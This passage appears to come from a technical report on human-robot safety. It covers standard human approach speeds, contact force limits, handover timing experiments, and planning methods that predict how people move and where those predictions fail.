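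The students' hands moved much faster from the shoulder-high button than from the waist-high one, because they could travel directly forward, helped by gravity, without first having to move back and turn. A robot cell usually has no start button that fixes where a worker's hands begin, so it is more cautious to plan for the faster movement.

The students' results probably show how fast young adults can reach when they try, which may be faster than they usually do. They had practised the movement and were reaching towards a padded wooden frame that could not hurt them. However, Garnett and colleagues excluded the fastest man in the shoulder-height test, who averaged 3.56 m/s, as a statistical outlier. This is questionable because the study was meant to find out how fast people can reach.

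ISO's speed of 2.0 m/s covers at least 90% of everyday reaches by a mixed group of workers, but it would be too low for most of the students reaching from shoulder height.

### Lunging, stumbling and running

In the press experiments, people stood still and moved mainly an arm, but someone who lunges also steps forward. If they step at 1.6 m/s while stretching out an arm at 2.0 m/s, their hand approaches the robot at 3.6 m/s until the arm is straight. The calculation can account for this if the intrusion allowance includes the length of an arm, but not if the allowance is only a few centimetres.

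Someone who stumbles can also exceed the standard speed. As a rough estimate, a falling person can be treated as a stiff rod of length L that tips over at the feet. When the rod leans at an angle θ, its top moves horizontally at

speed = cos θ × √(3gL(1 − cos θ))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a person 1.7 metres tall leaning at 30 degrees, this gives 2.2 m/s. Real people bend their knees and put out a foot, but someone who trips while walking also starts with some forward speed.

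A slow jog is about 2.5 to 3 m/s, and many fit adults can sprint at more than 6 m/s. The robot in the example would need 2.87 metres of separation from someone running towards it at 6 m/s, more than two and a half times the distance for someone walking.

ISO excludes running, jumping and falling from ISO 13855, and notes that other ways of approaching can be faster or slower than its figures. The standard also applies only to people aged 14 and over. ISO had no speed data for children for the first edition, so it used adult speeds until specific data became available, though it did adjust the calculation for how far children could reach. The current speed figures were therefore not meant to cover a seven-year-old playing chess with a robot, or a child running towards a humanoid in a shopping mall.

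### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting avoids much of this uncertainty, because a harmless contact is acceptable whenever it happens. The limits on force and pressure differ by body part.

IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, explains that engineers distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand, and the person cannot get away. In transient contact, the robot only pushes the person, who can move with the blow. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a clamped hand or finger to 140 newtons and generally allows twice as much in transient contact.

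The person's speed still affects a brief contact. If the body behaves like a spring, the peak force is approximately

force = closing speed × √(μk)

where k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the moving masses of the person and the robot. Take a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest, an upper body of 40 kg and an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, which together make μ 8 kg. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would then hit a person standing still with about 220 newtons, below the limit of 280 for a brief contact with the chest. If the person were walking towards the arm at 1.4 m/s, the force would be about 850 newtons. Some 630 of those newtons would occur even if the arm were stationary, so the robot would be responsible for only part of the excess.

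Trapped fingers are a harder problem. ISO/TS 15066 models the hand with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so the force on a clamped hand reaches 140 newtons in less than 2 mm. A robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers that distance in about 8 milliseconds. Unless padding or flexible joints absorb some of the movement, the arm has to move very slowly or stop almost at once. Stopping can also leave the finger trapped, so EU-OSHA says the robot may need to reverse.

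A limit on force alone does not protect against sharp tools. A force of 140 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre, but on a blade with a contact area of 0.1 square centimetres it produces 1,400. EU-OSHA therefore restricts the method to robots without sharp edges, but the robot may also be carrying something sharp. *Orienting safety assurance with outcomes of hazard analysis and risk assessment* (Chemweno, Pintelon and Decre, 2020) found that methods for avoiding collisions often overlook hazards around the robot, such as parts that stick out of a workpiece. The paper also found it unclear how designers should use a risk assessment to choose the right safeguards.

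The limits also assume an adult body. The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on different parts of 100 healthy adults' bodies until it began to hurt. Pain usually begins well before injury, so these limits are cautious for similar adults. They are less reliable for children, partly because children are shorter. A robot arm that would touch an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the limit for clamping is 65 newtons instead of 140.

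The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) funded a study, *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, of whether the approach in ISO/TS 15066, then still a draft, was likely to protect people adequately. The study examines the evidence for the force limits and the reliability of the methods for testing them. It also considers how people behave around robots, how often equipment fails and whether protective clothing helps in a collision. Even a well-chosen limit does not protect people if a worn part or a badly placed measuring device lets the robot exceed it.

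### Is the speed too low?

Since the 1980s, researchers have criticised using one fixed speed. After the experiment by Pizatella and Moll, NIOSH warned employers that OSHA's figure did not protect all press operators. It suggested they consider testing individual workers and fit fixed barriers for those with faster hands. Jensen and Stobbe later proposed replacing the fixed speed with a formula based on measured reaches, because hand speed varied with where the hand started and how far it travelled.

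ISO defends its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". It also lets the standard for a particular type of machine depart from the general rules, so a committee that expects people to run could require a higher speed. A 1982 US press standard kept the 1.6 m/s figure but noted that fast operators handling small parts might need a higher one.

Practical experience supports the assumed human speed less strongly than it seems to, because factory use tests the whole separation distance, including all the allowances, rather than the speed alone. Pilz says engineers use the longest of ten measured stopping times, so most stops are quicker than the calculation assumes. People also rarely walk straight at a moving machine. An assumed speed that was too low could therefore go unnoticed for years, especially because accident reports contain so little detail.

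Another reply is that full protection would make some machines impractical. Jensen explains that if engineers used 3.0 m/s at presses, the buttons would have to be so far from the press that operators would need to lean forward in every cycle to load it, and some could not reach it at all. He compares this with rules on falls, which may require an employer to provide protection only above a certain height, although some people are badly hurt falling from lower down. The committee accepts a compromise between safety and practicability.

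Jensen's argument applies less directly to robots. A robot cell usually has no button that must stay within arm's reach of the danger, so a larger distance mainly takes up floor space and reduces production, though both effects can be considerable. In the earlier example, a person anywhere within a circle of about 3.9 square metres would stop the robot. Planning for someone running at 3 m/s would enlarge the circle to 8.8 square metres, which could include the next workstation in a crowded factory.

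### Or does it cause needless stops?

Many robotics researchers complain of the opposite, that robots slow down or halt when nobody is in danger. In *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) write that such slowdowns reduce productivity and make it hard to predict how long a job will take. They trained a neural network to predict the slowdowns so that companies could schedule work around them.

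A fixed human speed is only one cause. Faroni and colleagues point out that many real installations do not calculate the distance continuously, as the formula allows, but use fixed zones or detect only whether someone is present. In the packing cell where they tested their method, the robot stopped if the worker came within 0.6 metres and ran at full speed only when the worker was more than 1.6 metres away. Zones like these slow the robot as much for someone walking away from it as for someone walking towards it.

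Robots that rely on power and force limiting can also lose time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. The robot then moves at that speed even when the worker is on the other side of the cell.

If a colleague walking past triggers a three-second stop 200 times in a shift, the robot loses ten minutes. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* warns that lower efficiency makes companies less willing to adopt robots that work alongside people. Frequent stops may also tempt managers to shrink the zones or switch off a sensor, although neither paper measures how often this happens.

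Both criticisms can be right, because a constant of 1.6 m/s is too low for the few people who run or fall towards a robot and too high for the many who are standing still or walking away. Raising it would protect the first group but make robots stop more often for the second.

A system that measures each person's speed can let the robot work closer to someone standing still and brake earlier for someone running. ISO/TS 15066 allows this, and requires engineers to assume 1.6 m/s only if the system does not measure the speed. But the system can't use a speed of zero for someone standing still, because that person may start moving just as the robot starts its next movement. If they accelerate at 3 m/s², they cover 0.24 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot in the example takes to stop. The robot then needs a separation of 0.71 metres instead of 1.11. For someone already running at 3 m/s, it can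 start braking at 1.67 metres or more.

The saving depends on sensors reliable enough for a safety function and on the chosen acceleration, which is another assumption about people. Forecasts of where a person will go, including those with statistical guarantees, could reduce the distance further for people who move like those in the training data. The fixed speed remains a reasonable choice for workplaces where everyone is a trained adult with no reason to run, particularly if the robot stops quickly.

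## Handover experiments on why people reach too early or too late

Handover experiments, in which a robot and a person pass an object between them, show that people base much of their timing on the robot's movements. When someone reaches too early or too late, the robot has often given a misleading or unclear cue. Safety standards, however, treat a person's speed as independent of what the robot does.

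### The stages of a handover

*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, by Strabala, Lee and colleagues, describes a physical process of getting close enough to transfer the object and a simultaneous exchange of information that guides the transfer. The table shows both processes for HERB, a home-assistance robot from Intel Labs Pittsburgh, as it hands someone a bottle.

| Stage | What the person waits for | What the robot waits for |
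|---|---|---|
| Approach | The robot to come within reach | Its arrival at the planned position |
| Signal of readiness | A movement that looks like an offer | Its arm to reach the handover pose |
| Reach | A clear idea of where and when the bottle will stop | A pull on the bottle |
| Transfer of grip | The bottle to come loose | A pull strong enough to register |
| Release | The robot's fingers to open | Its fingers to open, so that it can withdraw the arm |

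The robot HERB did not respond to a pull until its arm was in the handover pose. *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object* reports that human givers also respond to the reach itself, changing their grip according to how fast the other person reaches.

Receivers mostly watch the robot's hand. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* reports that it was hard to draw people's attention to the robot's face, because those new to robot handovers concentrated on the hand. They could easily miss a signal anywhere else on the robot.

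### Grabbing the bottle too early

In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) first watched the robot HERB serve drinks at a public demonstration. HERB picked up a bottle, turned 90 degrees towards the visitor, said "Please take the drink" and held on until someone pulled. If nobody pulled within ten seconds, it turned away and dropped the bottle in a bin.

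Of 147 handover attempts, 28 timed out and 90 ended with an experienced demonstrator taking the bottle. Newcomers took it in the other 29. They reached too early in 15, needed prompting in 7 and took the bottle smoothly in only 7, even though staff had told them what the robot would do.

The robot's posture helps explain both errors. HERB held the bottle in the same position throughout its turn, so the bottle came within reach before the robot was ready to let go. Nothing about the arm changed when the robot became ready, and some visitors did not realise it was offering them anything.

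Cakmak and colleagues proposed two remedies. Spatial contrast means using a handover pose that looks different from anything else the robot does with an object. Temporal contrast means carrying the object in a pose clearly different from the handover pose, so that the arm's movement into the handover pose shows people when to take the object. In an online survey, 50 people judged pictures of 15 poses, and an extended arm was the strongest sign of an offer.

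The researchers then tested both remedies on 24 people aged 20 to 45. Each person took a bottle eight times, twice in each of four conditions. Half watched the robot, while the other half did a computer task, pressing the space bar for every letter except X. Everyone had practised with a spoken prompt from the robot, which it then stopped giving. They had also been told to take the bottle as soon as possible.

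| How the robot carried the bottle | Handover pose | People who reached too early |
|---|---|---|
| Close to its body | Arm fully extended | 0 of 24 |
| Arm almost fully extended | Arm fully extended | 9 of 24 |
| Close to its body | Arm half extended | 0 of 24 |
| Arm almost half extended | Arm half extended | 3 of 24 |

The main measures were how long the robot, HERB, held out the bottle before the person took it, and how long the person held on to the bottle before getting it. Temporal contrast significantly shortened the second. Spatial contrast made no significant difference to either. People reached early most often when the arm was already extended during the approach. Six of the nine people in that condition had been watching the robot, and these six grabbed the bottle while HERB was still driving towards them and held on until they got it.

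An early reach could also cause a late one. After a failed pull, some people gave up and then waited longer than necessary to avoid failing again. These people would appear slow in a log of the robot's waiting times.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the clearer signal from the effect of the bottle's position. When the robot holds the bottle close to its body, the bottle is also farther away and partly hidden behind the robot's hand, so it is harder to grab early. Under either explanation, the robot's carrying pose determined whether people reached too soon.

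Grabbing the bottle from HERB too early only caused a delay because the robot kept hold of it, but grabbing a knife or a hot drink too early could hurt someone. The chess robot in Moscow may have given a similarly ambiguous cue when its arm moved away from the square halfway through a capture.

### Waiting to see where the arm is going

People may reach late because they cannot tell what the robot is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which is what an observer expects once they know the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly. If two cups stand close together, the direct path to the right-hand cup is predictable, but at first it looks almost the same as the path to the left-hand one. A path that swings wide to the right is more legible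 because it shows the goal sooner.

To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of what the observer will infer. The model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently, so a goal becomes less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × e^(−detour)

Each movement has a penalty that depends on its squared speed. The detour is the penalty for the path so far, plus the lowest penalty for finishing from there, minus the lowest penalty for the whole trip from the start. Suppose both cups are equally likely at first, and the path so far implies a detour of 0.1 for the right-hand cup and 2 for the left-hand one. The observer should then be 87% sure that the robot is heading for the right-hand cup. The planner searches for a path that makes this probability high as early as possible.

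*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) reports online tests with 432 people. Some participants watched videos and stopped each one once they knew the robot's goal. Legible paths scored 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The difference was significant but explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

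People disagree about what an efficient robot movement looks like. When the researchers asked five people how HERB would reach for an object, each gave a different answer. Exaggerating the movement stops helping beyond a certain point, because viewers begin to suspect that the robot is heading for neither object.

Legible motion had a larger benefit in a test with a real robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot that reached for one of several coloured cups. Each participant had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion.

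The whole task was not significantly faster, however, because some people started earlier but then hesitated and looked back to check. The slowest results came from a third type of motion, planned only to reach the cup without a collision. The researchers had chosen the least legible of several such paths, so this comparison overstates the problem, but it still shows how a robot can make someone late and then hurried. One participant, who had taken a long time to identify the cup, called out "Wait for me!" as she tried to catch up.

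*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) found similar effects in virtual reality, where people used a hand-held tool to take a peg from a simulated arm. They started earlier and moved more directly when the robot moved first than when it waited for them to start. In a second experiment, people started later and missed the peg more often when the arm kept accelerating until it stopped than when it slowed down smoothly. In a third, people reached more slowly when the arm turned the peg to its final angle only in the second half of its movement, and they missed more often than when it turned the peg beforehand or throughout the movement.

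In the second and third experiments, the arm held out the peg for only 550 milliseconds before withdrawing. The handover depended on the person reaching within that time, so many late reaches missed the peg.

### Matching the receiver's pace

An early, clear movement by the robot helps only if the person is free to respond. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015) began *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers* by studying how people deal with a busy partner. In eight pairs, one person took dishes from a rack and passed them to the other, who put them on a shelf. In one version of the task, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf.

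The givers slowed down for busy receivers and stopped if necessary. They paused 79 times in 96 handovers. They held the dish in front of their own body in 35 of these pauses and held it out in only 3. These givers were already using temporal contrast, since they rarely extended an arm until the receiver could take the dish.

The researchers then programmed a robot arm to behave similarly. A depth camera tracked the receiver's body, and software identified the current action by finding the 35 most similar moments in the recordings of human pairs. The software ignored the low-confidence results, which were about one in six, and was right about 92% of the time on the rest. If the receiver was still carrying or placing a dish after 1.36 seconds, the arm slowed down or paused.

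That threshold was the average time receivers needed when they had no second task. It is another timing assumption, based on 16 people aged 20 to 34, but a fairly safe one because the robot waits if a person is slower.

Another 24 people, aged 18 to 35, unloaded dishes with the arm in three modes. In the easy version of the task, they only had to put the dishes away. In the hard version, each dish came with an arithmetic problem whose answer showed where the dish belonged. The researchers measured completion time, idle time and how much of the time both partners were working. Participants also rated the robot's fluency, intelligence, awareness and patience.

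| Mode | What the arm did after a handover | Team performance in the hard task | Participants' ratings in the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Fetched the next dish and held it out at once | Best | Lowest |
| Adaptive | Began fetching the next dish, but slowed or paused if the person was busy | Middle | Higher |
| Reactive | Waited until the person had finished before fetching | Worst | Similar to adaptive |

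In the easy task, the arm's modes made no significant difference because people put each dish away faster than the arm could bring the next. In the hard task, one participant working with the proactive arm described "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate" while still solving a problem. Another found the reactive arm "almost too slow".

A company that looked only at output would choose the proactive mode, but this mode creates the kind of time pressure that tempts factory workers to reach in early. Huang and colleagues did not measure early reaches or mistakes, so their experiment does not show whether the proactive mode is more dangerous.

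### Acting on a guess

Unlike the adaptive arm, which responded to what the person was doing, an anticipating robot acts on what it expects the person to do next. *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) tested such a robot in a simulated factory that built carts. The person brought parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool that joined them. The robot counted which tool it had needed after each stage of assembly and used those counts to estimate which one it would need next.

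If the robot guesses right, it has the tool ready when the part arrives. If it guesses wrong, it has to take the tool back and fetch another. When all the tools are equally far away, the calculation for an empty-handed robot reduces to fetching early if

(1 − p) × w < h

Here p is the probability that the guess is right, w is the time a wrong guess adds, and h is the time the person is expected to take to bring the next part. If a wrong guess adds 10 seconds and the person is expected to take 4 seconds, the robot should fetch early only when p is above 60%.

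This rule assumes that the person will work in roughly the same order each time and will take time h, which the designers chose in advance instead of measuring. In one simulated situation with a consistent partner and h set to 250 time steps, the fifth trial was the first in which the robot fetched early. With h set to 100, it didn't do so until the sixteenth. With a less consistent partner, who brought a different part 30% of the time, the robot didn't start fetching early until after the twelfth trial.

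Hoffman and Breazeal then analysed results from 27 volunteers, who each built ten carts. Thirteen worked with the anticipating robot and 14 with one that waited for each part before fetching a new tool. In the second half of the session, the delays between the person putting down a part and the robot using its tool totalled about 7 seconds per cart with the anticipating robot and 14 seconds with the waiting one. People's best times were significantly faster with anticipation, but their average times were not.

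One likely reason is that people kept changing the order in which they worked. Some noticed that the robot behaved differently as it learned from them and experimented to find out why, which made the robot's predictions less reliable.

In this simulation, a wrong guess only wasted a trip. At a real workbench, the arm may also get in the way of the person's hands, so the person has to stop or reach around it. In a handover, a wrong guess can mean that the object arrives before the person has a free hand. Trained models can also make this mistake.

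People may not blame the robot when they reach too early or too late. In Hoffman and Breazeal's *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, an anticipating robot made a repeated joint task more efficient and fluent, but participants blamed themselves more. If workers react the same way, they may not report a robot with poor timing.

### Older, tired and untrained people

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people. In their user studies, handovers were faster and more comfortable when the robot adjusted to a moving receiver than when it assumed the person would stand still.

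Evidence about older people is less direct. *Designing for Difference* (2025) asked people to rate how robots behaved towards different partners. When the partner was older, people rated robots higher if they handed objects over, but such ratings do not show how quickly older people reach. *Do Aging and Dual-Tasking Impair the Capacity to Store and Retrieve Visuospatial Information*, which did not involve robots, measured how people grabbed a handhold after losing their balance. Older adults were 17 to 69 milliseconds slower than young adults on several timing measures. That difference is small, but it comes from an emergency reaction. Taking an object from an unfamiliar robot also involves deciding whether the robot is offering it, which could add much more time.

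Children differ more from the people tested. In the experiments on robot motion, pace and anticipation that report ages, participants were 18 to 61 years old.

The sessions were also short. Those run by Huang and colleagues lasted about 50 minutes, and each participant in Cakmak and colleagues' study took eight bottles. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people needed no more than four repetitions to adjust to how a robot handed over a cup. Months of practice might therefore prevent many early reaches, though a learned rhythm does not help when the robot's timing changes.

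Laboratory studies tend to exclude the people whose timing fits the robot worst. Keenan and Dessing excluded five people from their second and third experiments because they had missed the peg in more than half of the trials. Hoffman and Breazeal excluded someone who was inattentive, and Huang and colleagues excluded someone who did not follow instructions. Cakmak and colleagues left the first four handovers out of their waiting times to avoid the effects of unfamiliarity. These choices make it easier to compare robot movements, but a robot in a shop or hospital will regularly meet inattentive people who have never used it. The public demonstration, where about half of the newcomers' handovers began with an early reach, is probably a better guide to how people behave in such places.

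None of these experiments tested people at the end of a long shift or with a supervisor waiting. The closest condition was a second task, which may not affect people the way hurry does. In Cakmak and colleagues' experiment, people busy with a second task reached early less often than people watching the robot, often because they waited for the robot to stop completely. Someone in a hurry might instead watch closely and reach as soon as the object comes near.

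Distracted people may also miss a cue that depends on movement. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) therefore combines small movements with visual displays and speech.

Most participants in the tea-making experiment worked comfortably beside a robot arm that moved erratically, and Dragan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting may have made them trust it too much. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a robot's movements affect people's timing than of how large the effect will be in a particular workplace. A designer deciding how long a robot should hold out a tool to tired workers, for example, would need to measure those workers' timing.

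## Planning with predictions of people that may be wrong

A robot that assumes a fixed human speed has to keep clear of everywhere a person could get to. One that predicts where someone is heading needs less room, because it can pass close behind a person who is walking away. But the smaller margin is safe only while the prediction is right, so researchers have looked for ways to make a robot more cautious when people stop behaving as predicted.

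### A model of the next step

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, describe a small drone that crosses a room while someone walks through it. The drone's software assumes that the person has a goal, such as a door, and gives each possible next action a score, Q, for how well it serves that goal. The probability that the person chooses action a is then

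P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (sum of e^(βQ) over all possible actions)

If β is zero, every action is equally likely. If β is large, the person almost certainly takes the best-scoring action.

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person's behaviour, although researchers often call it the person's rationality. Someone who walks around spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, but if the drone's map does not include the spill, the model cannot explain the detour and a low β fits better.

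In the drone example, Q is minus the distance the person would walk by taking this step and then going straight to the goal. A step that adds one metre to the route therefore scores one point less than a direct step. Because the formula ignores time, standing still scores as highly as walking straight to the goal, so someone who stops abruptly does not lower the estimate of β. The drone estimates walking speed separately, as a running average of recent measurements, so the estimate lags when a person breaks into a run.

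### What one detour does to the prediction

The software estimates β by assigning a probability to each of about ten possible values and updating these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every step the person takes.

A simpler example has two values of β and two actions: the expected step (Q = 0) and a detour (Q = −1).

| | β = 5 (good fit) | β = 0.1 (poor fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a detour at this β | 0.7% | 47.5% |
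| Probability of this β at the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability after one detour | 0.11 | 0.89 |

At the start, the predicted chance of a detour is 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 47.5%, or about 5%. When the person makes one, the probability of the poor fit becomes

(0.1 × 0.475) / (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 0.475) ≈ 0.89

and the predicted chance of another detour rises to 42%. Confidence returns more slowly. It takes seven expected steps in a row to bring the probability of the poor fit back below 0.10, because the expected step is also fairly likely when β is 0.1.

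A long run of expected behaviour makes this calculation slow to adjust. If the person had first taken 20 expected steps, one detour would raise the probability of the poor fit to only about 0.00002, and the prediction would hardly change. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the probabilities slightly towards each other between observations, so that older steps count for less. The designer has to choose how fast this happens, and so has to assume how quickly people change their behaviour. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had no comparable correction.

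### Choosing a flight path

The software repeats the calculation for each future moment to estimate where the person might be. A high β produces a narrow band leading to the goal, and a low β spreads the prediction in all directions. The planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It also adds a margin for how far the drone might stray from its planned path.

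The 1% limit applies to each moment, so the risk over a whole flight can be higher. Ten moments with a 0.9% risk each would all pass, although the total risk could be from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but argue that constant replanning lets the drone abandon a path as the risk rises. However, the drone has limited ability to get out of the way because the planner moves it at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 m/s.

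### The coffee spill and the unknown goal

To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared three planners: one with β fixed at 10, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one that updated β during the flight.

| What the person did | Distance from the drone | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
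| Walked around a spill missing from the drone's map | Largest with updated β | Shortest with updated β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with updated β |

In the spill test, the planner with β fixed at 10 kept predicting a straight walk, so the drone held its course and came dangerously close. More surprisingly, the planner with β at 0.05 also let the drone come closer than the updating planner did. The paper doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that a very uncertain prediction spreads the probability too thinly. If the person could be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square room, the chance of finding them in any particular 30 cm square, the size of the collision zone, is only 0.7%. Without the margin for the drone's own errors, every point would then pass the 1% test.

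The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the fixed values were deliberately extreme and a moderate one might have done better. The recorded people also could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that people do not react, whereas real people might step aside or stop to look.

The method can also correct a learned predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) simulated a car crossing a junction at 21 m/s with right of way while another driver pulled out early. The predictor expected that driver to wait because the cars alongside were waiting. With confidence tracking, the software detected the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away. Without it, the software detected the danger only 5.8 metres before the line, and the cars crashed. This was a single scene, chosen to illustrate the method.

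Early versions were too slow for busy places, because the software had to consider every position a person might reach. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) write in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that robots therefore had to move slowly among at most two people. Their version uses a graphics processor to simulate many possible walks in parallel, each with its own goal and β, and updates the prediction 125 times a second. They tested it on a real robot among several people. The designer still has to list the possible goals, such as the shelves in a grocery store, and choose the acceptable risk. In their example, the planner heavily penalises a path only when the chance of a collision at some moment reaches 10%, ten times the limit in the drone study.

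### When no path looks safe

Wider predictions protect people who behave unexpectedly, but leave the robot less space. In a crowd, the areas where people might be can merge and block every route. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call the result the freezing robot problem: the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot halts or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

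Trautman and Krause argue that making the predictions more precise does not address the main cause of the problem. In his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Trautman explains that even if the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk, the paths of four people approaching shoulder to shoulder will fill the corridor, and the planner will find no gap. As the number of people in a fixed space grows, the best remaining path gets worse, and uncertainty about where they will walk can only worsen it further.

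People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. A planner that treats their paths as fixed does not account for this. A planner could instead assume that people will give way whatever the robot does, but Trautman rejects this as dangerous because the robot would move as if it controlled the crowd.

His solution is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The software starts with the paths each person and the robot would probably take alone. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

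1 − α × e^(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If α is 0.99 and 2h² is 0.5 metres (example values chosen here), the factor is 0.01 if the two paths meet, 0.87 if they stay one metre apart and 0.98 if they stay two metres apart. The most probable combination is usually one in which everyone moves aside a little, and the robot follows its own path in that combination.

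This planner also assumes that people will notice the robot and start to make room before it reaches them. If someone keeps walking straight ahead, new observations gradually outweigh that assumption and the robot goes around them. Whether it does this in time depends on its speed and on how late the person's intention becomes clear.

### A robot in a lunchtime crowd

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a Caltech cafeteria. Over about three months, a robot repeatedly tried to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. People hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a torso-like shape, a head and a sun hat.

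An operator stayed within a few metres. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner's model of people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| They walk to likely destinations and ignore the robot | 126 | 63% |
| They and the robot make room for each other | 89 | 28% |
| They make room and walk to likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

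The planner in the first row often sent the robot creeping along the walls to avoid the crowd, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A fourth planner moved the robot straight ahead and slowed or stopped it whenever a collision seemed possible. This was always safe, but the robot made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the robot by remote control also had no unsafe runs, and did better than the autonomous planners at every crowd density.

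These results support modelling cooperation, but the operator's presence probably affected how the crowd behaved, and the operator also decided when to stop the robot. The 488 completed runs came from about 800 attempts. At very high densities (above 0.8 people per square metre), the cooperative planners also failed consistently.

Trautman and colleagues also noticed that people found a stationary robot hard to interpret, because they couldn't tell whether it was switched off or waiting for them. Factory workers face the same uncertainty when an arm pauses. When blocked, the cooperative robot turned in place as it searched for a way through, which showed that it was still active. One customer kept stepping in front of it as it turned.

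Later methods reduce freezing without eliminating it. *Frozone* (2020) steers the robot away from areas where it might get stuck, but the paper acknowledges that the robot may still freeze if people do not cooperate. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also concludes that robots need some model of mutual avoidance.

Learned policies can avoid freezing but collide with people instead. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal found in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) that a conventional planner stayed safe in dense simulated crowds but often froze, while existing learned policies collided when crowds were denser than in training. They trained their own policy with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a space of nine square metres. With up to 21 pedestrians, it reached the goal in over 99% of trials but avoided collisions in only 86%. A robot that bumps into someone on one trip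 in seven would be unacceptable in most public places, even if it seldom froze.

*HiCrowd* (2026) reports better results from a science museum on a holiday. A robot designed to move with the flow of a crowd made 20 trips, often among about ten people, without a significant collision or freeze. But 20 trips without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle.

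### A bound based on past errors

None of these planners provides a reliable figure for how often its predictions will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide one for almost any predictor. Engineers run the predictor on recordings it did not train on, measure how far each prediction was from where the person went, and choose a radius that covers most of those errors.

Suppose engineers have recorded 99 errors in predicting a person's position, sorted from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th error is 95%. A circle around the predicted position, with the 95th error as its radius, will contain the person at least 95% of the time. To raise that to 99.99%, the engineers need at least 9,999 recorded errors.

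The calculation requires no theory of human behaviour, but it is valid only if future people behave like the recorded ones. Its guarantee also holds only on average, so if one person in 20 runs and the rest walk, a circle that contains every walker and misses every runner still meets the 95% target.

The robot can undermine the guarantee by changing course, because people then move differently. To account for this, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, simulate how people would react to each proposed path and recalculate the radius from those simulations. The guarantee then depends on the simulated people, who all follow a standard rule for avoiding collisions. *CoCoNav* (2026) instead adjusts the radius as new errors come in. Under certain conditions, this limits the average number of misses over a long period, but several misses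 could still occur close together when someone suddenly behaves differently.

### Estimating dangerous failures per hour

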